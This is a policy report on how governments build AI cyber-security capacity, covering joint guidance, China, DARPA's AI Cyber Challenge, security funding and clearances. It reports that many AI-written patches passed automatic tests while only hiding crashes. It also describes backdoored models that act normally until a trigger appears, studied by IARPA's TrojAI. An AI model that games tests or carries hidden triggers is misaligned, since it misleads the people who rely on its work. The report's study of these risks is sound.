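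ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, first prepared its analysis of AI cyber risks with five French institutions, including the defence ministry's AI agency and the data protection regulator. Agencies from 19 countries then co-signed the English version, according to ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025). The signatories of that version, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), include cyber agencies, intelligence services and at least one government ministry. ANSSI started from the 2023 guidelines, so many signatories were endorsing ideas they had already accepted. How much each signatory changed the draft is not public.

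Short warnings need less preparation. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint statement urging senior decision-makers to strengthen their defences against attacks that use frontier AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) then repeated the call in its own statement of 24 June to Canadian organisations, which would recognise the agency's name.

### What smaller agencies gain

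Co-signing lets an agency with few AI specialists publish guidance that others have researched, and its staff may learn something by reviewing the draft. But it does not give the agency people who can test a model, computers to run it on or permission from its developer. New Zealand's cyber agency signed the first two guidance papers from the NSA's centre, which shows that it agreed with the advice but is little evidence of its own expertise.

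Publication counts are therefore a poor measure of capacity. CSE's annual report for 2025–26 counts 41 guidance publications and 28 joint ones, across all of cyber security. It once calls the joint ones "joint endorsement publications", which suggests that Canada's contribution to many of them was mainly its approval. The 41 are better evidence of what the agency can do by itself.

Smaller agencies gain more when partners share tools or staff. In its AI strategy, CSE planned to develop ways to check and deploy models built by other Five Eyes members. A Canadian analyst could then use an American or British model that Canada had not paid to develop, though CSE would need enough skill to judge whether it worked. CSE's researchers also hold sessions with their counterparts in the alliance. Outside the Five Eyes, Kühn ended his 2025 talk by inviting foreign agencies to cooperate with the BSI.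 He offered expert exchanges, joint publications and talks, and "possibly" temporary staff placements, which he listed last with a question mark. A small agency would probably learn more from placements than from another joint paper, but placements are harder to arrange.

Even without any of this, a government can benefit from a partner's tests, as Australia and Germany did with Mythos. It then knows roughly what the model can do, but it cannot test anything new, such as whether the model could break into the software its own hospitals use. It also depends on the partner keeping its access and sharing the results. Pralle and colleagues point out that Germany will remain in this position until it has built up its own institute.

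### China

The best-documented Chinese testing concerns what chatbots may say. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads the system, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, co-issued the rules. "Security" here includes politically unacceptable content, which the American and British tests do not cover.

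China also has a state centre for evaluating the security of information technology, which Western researchers link to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Such a body could test AI models for hacking ability, but its existence is not evidence that it does. The 2023 rules do not settle whether it does either, because they cover services for the public, not secret use of models by the intelligence services or the armed forces.

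Foreign warnings about Chinese AI mostly concern companies. In her closed meeting with German members of parliament, Plattner said that firms such as Alibaba seemed close to building models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos. She also said that several Chinese suppliers had stopped updating models they had released openly, possibly because they were moving development in-house and out of public view. She worried that they might not follow Anthropic in giving trusted partners early access. In Antena 3's account of her concerns, she does not say which Chinese agency tests these models.

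Outsiders can examine the models that Chinese companies release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. If those companies keep their strongest models private, foreign governments will lose this source of information and have to depend on intelligence that they are unlikely to publish.

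## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and buying expertise through research funding

A government can also pay outsiders to develop expertise that its own agencies lack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has worked this way since 1958. It has no laboratories. About 100 programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years, choose problems and pay universities and companies to work on them. The short terms attract scientists who would not take a permanent government job, but the agency loses their experience when they leave.

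DARPA funds research in several ways. Contracts and grants pay for research whether or not it succeeds. "Other transactions" are agreements that avoid many of the usual procurement rules, which makes it easier to work with companies and universities that rarely deal with the government. Prizes pay only for results, so DARPA does not have to guess which team has the best idea. DARPA does not normally operate what it funds, so it looks for a military service, another agency or a company to take over the results, a step it calls transition.

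The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, combined prizes with funding that resembled grants. DARPA's *AIxCC* lists $29.5 million in prize money, of which $7 million went to small businesses in the initial phase. Each of the seven finalists received $2 million, and the prizes for the final were worth $8.5 million (DARPA, 2025). The agency had therefore committed about 70% of the money before the final began, and the teams could use it to pay engineers. ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, was a partner because hospitals depend on much of the software involved.

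### The task and the scoring

The teams had to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. DARPA had held an earlier contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which was won in 2016 by Mayhem, a machine built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure (DARPA, 2016). The machines in that contest worked on simplified programs written for a special operating system, whereas AIxCC used real open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which many companies and hospitals run.

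The organisers copied real projects and planted flaws in them. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. In some challenges the system had to search a whole project, and in others it had to check a recent change to the code. Some challenges also came with a warning from a static analyser, a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it. These tools raise many false alarms, so the system had to judge whether the warning was right.

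| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch: a change that removes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a static analyser's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: a correct or incorrect link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to +7 |

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, the main published analysis of the contest, that the points reflected how much developer time each submission saved or wasted. Submissions other than bundles earned full points at the start of a challenge and half at the deadline. The organisers also reduced a team's total on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. A team that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is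 the share of correct submissions. Under this rule, a team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, so teams could risk a few guesses but not many.

### What the systems found and repaired

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, which exposed two mistakes in the competition's design. A system could score for patching a flaw only if it had also proved the flaw existed, which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them. Each software project also needed its own engineering work before a system could run on it. For the final, the organisers checked patches against every team's proofs and adopted the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source projects.

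The final took place in August 2025. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, and each had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
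| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final are the corrected ones in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later reduced the number to 63, so early reports, such as CyberScoop's, give lower rates of 77% found and 61% repaired. The 68% repair rate is 43 of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's page describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The systems repaired 80% of the 54 flaws they found. These totals combine seven systems, so anyone who installed just one should expect lower rates.

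The competition uncovered real flaws as well as planted ones. DARPA (2024) reported one real flaw from the semifinal, in the SQLite3 database program. The final produced 18, of which 12 were in Java software and six in C software. The software's own developers had already found and fixed one of the six in C. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java software.

Later checks produced different totals, though DARPA's page still gives 18. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, engineers reproduced all 27 candidates but found that some were not security problems. For example, the Apache POI project, which makes a library for reading office documents, tells users to expect errors when the library processes a file, so an input that only causes an error is not a vulnerability in POI.

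### The cost of a success

DARPA says a competition task cost about $152 on average, and compares this with the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison favours the automated systems. The $152 is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, according to DARPA's slides from the event, which the runner-up, Trail of Bits, published as *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A correct verdict on a warning therefore counts as much as a repair, whereas companies usually pay rewards for a confirmed flaw.

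According to the same slides, the seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, including $82,000 on the models. That works out to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one repaired. These figures overstate what a single user would pay, because several teams often found the same flaw. They also leave out salaries for two years of development, which cost far more than the computing.

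### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with a system called ATLANTIS. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, won $3 million for second place, and Theori, with staff in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million for third.

The conventional part of ATLANTIS was fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it fail. A fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters those again. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the program, but this also limits it. Most random changes to a PDF file, for example, make the file invalid, so the program rejects it before reaching the code that contains the flaw.

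Language models can read the code and work out what a valid input looks like. In ATLANTIS, they wrote small scripts that generated such inputs for the fuzzer. Models also looked for suspicious places in the code and tried to build a crashing input directly, with one agent working out how to reach the suspicious line and another how to trigger the flaw. If they failed, their attempts still gave the fuzzer better starting points. ATLANTIS also turned the conditions along a path through a program into equations and solved them to find an input that would follow that path.

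The system then used conventional tools to run each input and submitted it only if the program failed. If a model was wrong about a flaw, this wasted some computing time but did not produce a false report.

Repair followed a loop:

1. A language model studies the failure and proposes a cause.
2. It writes a patch.
3. The system rebuilds the software, runs the crashing input again and runs the project's own tests.
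4. If anything fails, the error goes back to the model, which tries again.

ATLANTIS had eight repair agents of different designs and accepted the first valid patch from any of them. Other teams relied on models less, or used them differently. Trail of Bits gave cheaper models small, well-defined jobs, and 42-b3yond-6ug used models mainly to help its fuzzers.

### What decided the contest

Reliability explains most of the gap between the winner and the others. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits with 219.4. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because of Wireshark, a network analysis program whose compiled test files take up about a terabyte of disk space. In the system built by Lacrosse, which came last, the computer that assigned work ran out of memory and failed. Theori was ahead of Trail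 of Bits before scores were reduced for inaccuracy, but too many of its patches were wrong and it finished 8.7 points behind.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws to see how much the complicated systems had added. Plain fuzzing found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 that plain fuzzing missed, 15 of them in challenges where the system had to examine a recent change. This suggests that language models help most when someone can tell them roughly where to look.

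The researchers tested repair by giving two simple AI agents the crashing inputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, repaired 33 of the 63 flaws using a model released in February 2025, and the other agent repaired 31. According to the paper, a system that applied such ordinary methods without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

In the same experiment, many machine-written patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong. Experts who read the patches rejected 38% of those from Claude Code and 46% of those from the other agent. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours. For the two highest-scoring contest systems, between 16% and 21% of patches were wrong. An agency that installed such patches without reading them would still break some of its software.

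Members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that organised the contest, co-wrote the paper, so they have an interest in the contest's reputation. But they had the complete competition data, and their finding that standard methods would have achieved a lot does not flatter either group.

### Open code that nobody else could run

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, reports that DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems and helped them commercialise the technology. Four teams released their code on the day of the results, and the other three did so later.

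*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, more than six months after the contest, hardly anyone outside the original teams could run the published systems. The teams had written their software for the contest's cloud, which the organisers had shut down. ATLANTIS needed more than 20 virtual machines. Only four of the seven teams had added a version or a guide for running their system locally, and nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's repair tool.

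Chin and his colleagues, most of them from Team Atlanta, wrote a common framework called OSS-CRS, which runs on a local machine and limits how much a system may spend on language models. They moved ATLANTIS onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took over the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). A slide in *OSS-CRS*, a 2026 OpenSSF talk, described the original systems as "Open Sourced! But largely unmaintained…".

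Some of the teams kept looking for vulnerabilities after the competition. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain, whose system came fourth, has since found 62 in 26 projects. Maintainers, the developers who look after these projects, had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine. The 42-b3yond-6ug team found 12 in the Linux kernel and related software. These results are useful, but in each case the researchers ran their own tool on other people's software. There is much less evidence of maintainers adopting the tools themselves.

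Maintainers have reason to be wary of automated reports. The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, closed its reward scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. OpenSSF therefore had specialists reproduce the contest's findings before anyone contacted the projects.

Adoption by government agencies is harder to see. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that put the technology into software for critical infrastructure. The closest thing to a product for agencies is Parcata, a tool for finding and repairing flaws that the defence contractor Leidos, which now owns Kudu Dynamics, announced in July 2026. Leidos (2026) said the contest had validated its technology, but the company was still running the tool on its own code and named no government customer.

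### Have commercial models overtaken the systems?

Commercial models, including cheaper ones, have improved a great deal since the contest. By August 2026, researchers were increasingly worried about the cheaper models' hacking ability (Johnson, 2026, *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch vulnerabilities (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Customers can now buy, as a service, much of what the finalists had to build.

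Commercial work is also larger in scale. Trail of Bits, the contest's runner-up, now runs a project with OpenAI called Patch the Planet. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reported that by 25 October Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects. The contest uncovered 18 real flaws in six days. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Patch the Planet ran for months, used human engineers, and counts findings that may not all be serious flaws.

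But repair is still slow. The project had written patches for 679 of its findings, and maintainers had accepted 466. The other 1,316 findings were waiting for a patch. Trail of Bits checked more than 130 changes that projects had already accepted and found 21 that had damaged something else. The company says none of these weakened a security protection.

A fair test of whether the 2026 models have overtaken the contest systems would run both on the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues did this only with the early-2025 model. The test gets harder to repeat as the challenges are published, because newer models may have been trained on the answers. The comparison is also complicated because the contest systems were built on commercial models, with about 94% of their model spending going to Anthropic and OpenAI. Switching to a newer model should therefore improve an old system. Zhang and colleagues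 expect better models to allow simpler systems, but think conventional checks will remain necessary because models still make things up.

On this evidence, the commercial models have probably overtaken the finalists' systems at finding flaws. The method of proving each flaw and testing each repair has remained more useful than the finalists' code.

### Programmes on the security of AI itself

AIxCC used AI to protect ordinary software. DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, also fund research on attacks against AI systems.

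| Programme | Agency | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | DARPA | Defend AI against inputs designed to deceive it |
| SABER | DARPA | Build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses |
| AI Forge | DARPA, with the National Science Foundation | Research on the foundations of AI security |
| CLARA | DARPA | Combine machine learning with logical proof |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Detect backdoors hidden in AI models |
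| BENGAL | IARPA | Find and reduce weaknesses in language models used for intelligence work |

GARD dealt with attacks such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. It did not produce a general defence, and attackers can still defeat most proposed defences. Its lasting products are testing tools, including Armory, which runs standard attacks against a defence and measures how well it holds up. GARD also paid for work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defences that IBM had started. Researchers use these tools, and in 2024 DARPA began handing GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the armed forces.

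SABER began in 2025 and applies the same concern to equipment in the field, such as drones and vehicles that use AI. Publishing its full results would help an enemy defeat this equipment, so much of the work will probably remain secret. Horizon cites AI Forge, a newer program, as an example of how DARPA could contribute to the robustness and control work that NSPM-11 requires. CLARA, which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2026, starts from the view that developers usually add logical reasoning to a language model as an afterthought, which gives only weak assurance. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, describes the plan to build the reasoning and the model together, so that a system can support its conclusions with proofs.

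IARPA started TrojAI in 2019 to find out whether a backdoor in a model can be detected without knowing what triggers it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, which might be a particular phrase or a small mark in an image. NIST trained large numbers of models, planted backdoors in some of them, and scored research teams on how well they identified the tampered ones. Detecting backdoors in large language models is still an unsolved problem, and CAISI now has to look for them in models from rival countries.

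BENGAL deals with problems that matter to analysts, such as a model repeating false claims from a poisoned source or passing information to someone who should not have it. The NSA faces the second problem with compartmented information when it puts commercial models on top-secret networks.

### What remains when a programme ends

The government gained few new staff from AIxCC. Its programme manager, Andrew Carney, held a temporary post, as is usual at DARPA, and the engineers who built the systems work for universities and companies. The government also funded some expertise abroad, since the winning team included Samsung and two Korean universities.

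The knowledge is mostly public, so any agency can use it, but it has gaps. The organisers collected data mainly to monitor and score the contest while it ran, and teams chose which records to upload. Zhang and colleagues often could not establish why a system had failed. They argue that future contests should record each system's intermediate results, and that the organisers should enter a simple system of their own for comparison. The planted flaws might also have helped the agencies that built the classified hacking benchmark in 2026, but because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies used them.

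The tools survived the loss of the contest's cloud because other people maintained them. The code then depended on a framework from Georgia Tech and an industry foundation to host it. A government agency could still run OSS-CRS on its own software, but it would need engineers and computing to do so.

The network of contractors has lasted longest. Shellphish, a team of academic hackers, reached the final in both 2016 and 2025. Trail of Bits and Kudu Dynamics are still working on the same problem, and the government could hire either. But it has no priority over other clients, and OpenAI enlisted Trail of Bits first, for its project on open-source software. Britain's LASR, which has a smaller budget, also risks losing the expertise it funds to other clients.

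TrojAI suggests a way for government to keep more of the expertise it funds. NIST, a permanent government body, ran the tests, so it gained experience in building them and kept the collection of models. In AIxCC a contractor did the equivalent work, and much of that experience now belongs to Leidos.

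## Budgets and computing power compared

DARPA published the prize money for its AI Cyber Challenge, $29.5 million, but few AI security programmes have such a clear figure. Agencies often publish only the total for a much larger budget, or nothing at all, so any comparison with the civilian institutes depends on what each sum covers.

Governments spend this money on use, protection and evaluation. Use means running AI models for an agency's own work, such as searching intercepted messages. Protection means defending AI systems, or defending other systems against attackers who have AI. Evaluation means testing AI models. A government may have good reasons to pay for all three, but it will not learn whether a new model is dangerous just by buying AI for its analysts.

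### What the civilian institutes receive

In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million through CAISI. U.S. House members (2026) cited the same figures when they asked the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work fully. CAISI's share is at most 18% of the $55 million and about half a percent of NIST's budget.

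CAISI received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Paying 40 specialists the top federal salary of around $250,000 would use up a year's funding, leaving nothing for computing.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has introduced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee advanced it in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more money, partly to recruit people who can test models. The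 bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million. It is unclear whether that total includes any of the extra £120 million that the government promised in October. UK AISI also has computing power that may not appear in its budget. When ministers founded the institute, they promised it priority access to the national supercomputers they were building for AI research.

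### The $9 billion plan

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the story as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The figure comes from unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman complained of "unverified claims" but did not deny the figure. Congress still had to provide the money.

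Some of the $9 billion would pay for data centres and equipment that can support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which joins a conventional processor to the graphics processors that run AI models. The newspaper did not report how the money would be split between chips and buildings, or among the agencies. The administration was also "reprogramming" $800 million to get computing power sooner. This means moving money that Congress has already provided for something else, which does not require a new spending law. The newspaper did not say which programmes lost the money.

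Power and cooling add to the cost because engineers pack these chips close together. A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips each hold part of it and constantly exchange results, which is faster over short distances. Nvidia's standard Grace Blackwell cabinet holds 72 graphics processors and draws around 120 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Many older data centres can supply only about a tenth of that to each cabinet.

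Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat. Fans would have to push almost 7 cubic metres of air through the cabinet every second to remove 120 kilowatts, if the air warms by 15°C. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so about 2 litres a second would be enough. An agency with an older building therefore has to install pipes, pumps and new electrical equipment before it can switch the chips on, and it may need a larger connection to the grid. The chips are probably still the biggest expense, but power and cooling determine whether the agency can use a building it already has.

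### Why classified computing is scarce

An intelligence agency cannot rent extra computing power for a week of secret work, as a company can, because its classified networks never connect to the public internet. They run in separate data centres with stricter security, and cloud companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres to this use. The agencies mostly run their classified models on Amazon's cloud. In 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion programme to upgrade its government cloud, and the agencies will presumably pay for some of it through their bills.

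The agencies also budgeted too little for these facilities in earlier years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and they now want chips that are in short supply everywhere. Even Anthropic has had to limit use of Claude at busy times.

As a result, the newest models can be available to the public before intelligence analysts can use them on secret material. In May 2026 the shortage was making it hard for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, because those versions needed Grace Blackwell chips. Claude Mythos ran better on the new chips but could run on older ones. This was one reason Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, allowed the NSA to keep using Mythos after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

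Money would remove only one obstacle. If the NSA wanted the newest OpenAI model on a top-secret network, it would first need a contract, since OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA in May. A cloud provider would also need a secure data centre with the right chips, and officials expected a significant delay in building one even if Congress funded it immediately. Nvidia usually releases a new chip every year, so a data centre that takes two years to build may open with outdated hardware.

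Agencies could instead use unclassified networks to work on some problems, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. The NSA would take the same risk if it ran its classified hacking benchmark on a developer's servers.

Testing a model needs far less computing than everyday use, because a test lasts days or weeks while thousands of analysts may want to use a model every day. The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together spent $359,000 on computing and language models during the final. A secret test would cost more, because the NSA cannot rent classified hardware by the hour as easily as the finalists rented theirs. Even so, the NSA could probably test new models with a small part of what $9 billion would buy.

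### The Pentagon's requests

The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026 for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and several new data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The data centres would meet the standards of a SCIF, a facility secured against eavesdropping where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The Pentagon now has scattered clusters of chips and wants to manage its computing centrally. It has been adding commercial AI models to battle management, threat analysis and supply planning, and an official said the new computers would also support AI elsewhere in the federal government.

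MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a larger figure, $46 billion, for government-owned AI infrastructure. That total probably includes the AI Arsenal, so adding the two figures would probably count some money twice. Either could also overlap with the $9 billion, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

Contracts with model developers are much smaller. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though it may have spent far less. In May 2026 officials were finalising a separate contract for the NSA to keep using Anthropic's models. That contract was classified, so its price will probably stay secret.

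### What Congress has decided

Congress handles intelligence spending through authorisation bills, which set policy and recommend amounts, and appropriation bills, which provide the money. By mid-November 2026 it had not publicly approved the $9 billion in either.

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its authorisation bill by 14 votes to 3 on 21 May, the same week that the $9 billion became public. The amounts are in a classified annex. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the annex goes to the appropriations committees and the president, and its schedule of amounts will have the force of law if the bill passes. The senators may therefore have endorsed or cut the $9 billion without the public knowing.

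In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that its own version would "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier models and their use in intelligence and cyber missions. The public text contains no amounts (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). According to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026), the bill would also write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand it. The amount for this is not public either.

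The $46 billion for the Pentagon's AI infrastructure was part of $350 billion in defence spending that the administration wanted Congress to provide through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Appropriators in both chambers disliked the idea. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complained that almost a year after Congress approved the previous year's reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

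On 16 November the same committee released a defence bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. The largest items named in *Defense, 2027*, by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, are $40.6 billion for munitions, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters, a total of $55.7 billion. That leaves at most about $13 billion of the $46 billion for AI computers, and probably less because drones were also on the list.

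That bill was still a committee proposal. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 by the start of that fiscal year. A temporary law was funding the government until 11 December, and it was unclear whether the reconciliation bill would pass, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Temporary laws like this mostly continue the previous year's spending and usually prevent agencies from starting new programmes. The $800 million was the only part of the intelligence plan that agencies could clearly have begun to spend.

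### The figures side by side

| Item | Amount | Period and status | Mainly pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026, approved | Evaluation and standards | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI under Obernolte's bill | $20m a year | 2027–2032, proposed | Evaluation and standards | Roll Call |
| UK AISI | About $80m a year | 2026, calculated from a ratio | Evaluation, some protection | Associated Press |
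| Canadian institute | C$50m | Five years, initial funding | Evaluation and research | Canadian industry department |
| Australian institute | A$29.9m | Announced November 2025 | Evaluation | Failure First |
| German institute | €60m to at least €75m a year | Proposals, August 2026 | Evaluation | Pralle and colleagues |
| LASR | £8.22m | Launch funding, November 2024 | Protection | LASR |
| AI Cyber Challenge prizes | $29.5m | 2023–2025 | Protection | DARPA |
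| Intelligence agencies' chips and data centres | $9bn | Requested, not publicly approved by Congress | Mostly use | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Faster computing purchases | $800m | Reprogrammed, 2026 | Mostly use | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Pentagon contracts with four developers | Up to $200m each | Signed mid-2025 | Use | Pentagon |
| AI Arsenal | $29.5bn | Fiscal 2027, requested | Mostly use | DefenseScoop |
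| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46bn | Fiscal 2027, requested; may include the AI Arsenal | Mostly use | MeriTalk |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Not published | Not published | Protection and evaluation | None |

The division by purpose is approximate because the sources do not break down any of the large American sums. The labels follow what officials said the money was for.

The $9 billion is 900 times CAISI's annual budget and more than 110 times UK AISI's. The AI Arsenal request is 2,950 times CAISI's budget. But the request may never be funded, and CAISI's budget is annual, whereas a data centre is mostly a one-off purchase. If the equipment lasted five years, the $9 billion would come to $1.8 billion a year, or 180 times CAISI's budget.

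The bigger problem with these ratios is that they compare money for using AI with money for testing it. Using chips to help analysts find overlooked messages does not show the government how well a new model can hack. The House committee's summary describes the purpose of its extra money for frontier models as "access and use".

Use and evaluation overlap, though. Officials said the chip shortage was delaying both testing and use, so some of the new hardware would help testers. People who work with a model every day also learn where it fails. A government with its own computers can run an open-weight model, or one that a developer lends it, without sending its questions to the developer. The new data centres could also improve protection if their security made models harder to steal.

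If the $9 billion is spread over five years, the security agencies would match CAISI's whole budget by devoting 0.6% of it to testing, and UK AISI's by devoting 4.4%. They may well do so, but nothing public shows it. Testing also requires specialists to design the tests and interpret the results, so an extra $10 million for specialists at CAISI could add more to the government's understanding of new models than an extra $10 million of chips at the NSA.

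Security agencies do have more money for AI in total. Even without the requests that Congress has yet to settle, the $800 million in reprogrammed funds is 80 times CAISI's annual budget. But the evidence does not establish that they have more for protection and evaluation. The AI Security Center might have a larger budget than CAISI, but the NSA does not publish it. The British figures suggest the opposite, since UK AISI gets roughly eight times as much each year as LASR received at its launch, although GCHQ's spending on AI is secret. Evaluation needs little money compared with what Washington plans to spend on using AI. Obernolte's $100 million a year for CAISI would be a little over 1% of that $9 billion.

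## Security clearances, hiring and limits on publication

An agency with money for AI specialists still has to get them cleared, and that can take longer than a developer takes to release its next model. At the NSA, hiring a machine learning researcher from a company or university goes roughly like this:

1. The applicant must be a US citizen. Permanent residence is not enough, which rules out many of the researchers working in American AI companies.
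2. The applicant completes a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. AI researchers often have co-authors or relatives abroad, so investigators have more to check.
3. Investigators verify the answers and interview people who know the applicant. The NSA adds a polygraph test and a psychological assessment.
4. Officials decide whether to grant a top-secret clearance and access to compartmented information.
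5. The researcher starts work in a secure building, leaves phones outside and cannot take the work home.

In late 2024 the Pentagon's vetting agency took about eight months on average to process a top-secret clearance, though the NSA runs its own checks and its times may differ. A 2004 law had set a target of 60 days for most cases. Testers often assess a new AI model much faster than agencies process clearances. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese company released the model. At the 2024 pace, a researcher who applied for a clearance on the release date would get a decision in February 2027. Agencies can avoid the wait by hiring people who already have clearances, but few of those people have trained a large model.

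The ordinary federal salary scale stops just short of $200,000, and only special pay rules allow more. The limits on publishing may put researchers off as much as the pay, because their reputations depend on their papers. For the rest of their lives, former staff must submit anything they write about their work for official review. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the agreements that require this, in a case against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but Snepp still had to hand over what he earned from it.

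### Hiring at UK AISI

UK AISI advertised research posts in 2025 at between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills on top of normal civil service pay. The top figure is worth about $190,000, so the institute does not pay more than American agencies, but it places fewer restrictions on applicants and staff. Its advertisements welcomed applicants of any nationality, and most posts required only the lower levels of vetting. Staff publish papers under their own names, which gives them a public record of their work when they change jobs.

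GCHQ generally requires British citizenship and Developed Vetting, the most intrusive of the usual checks. Applicants for this vetting are normally expected to have lived in the United Kingdom for several years. Some of the institute's work also needs higher clearances, because it tests whether models could help someone make a weapon. But the institute can hire a foreign specialist first and restrict what they see, which is much harder in an organisation where nearly everything is secret.

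### Tours, reserves and contractors

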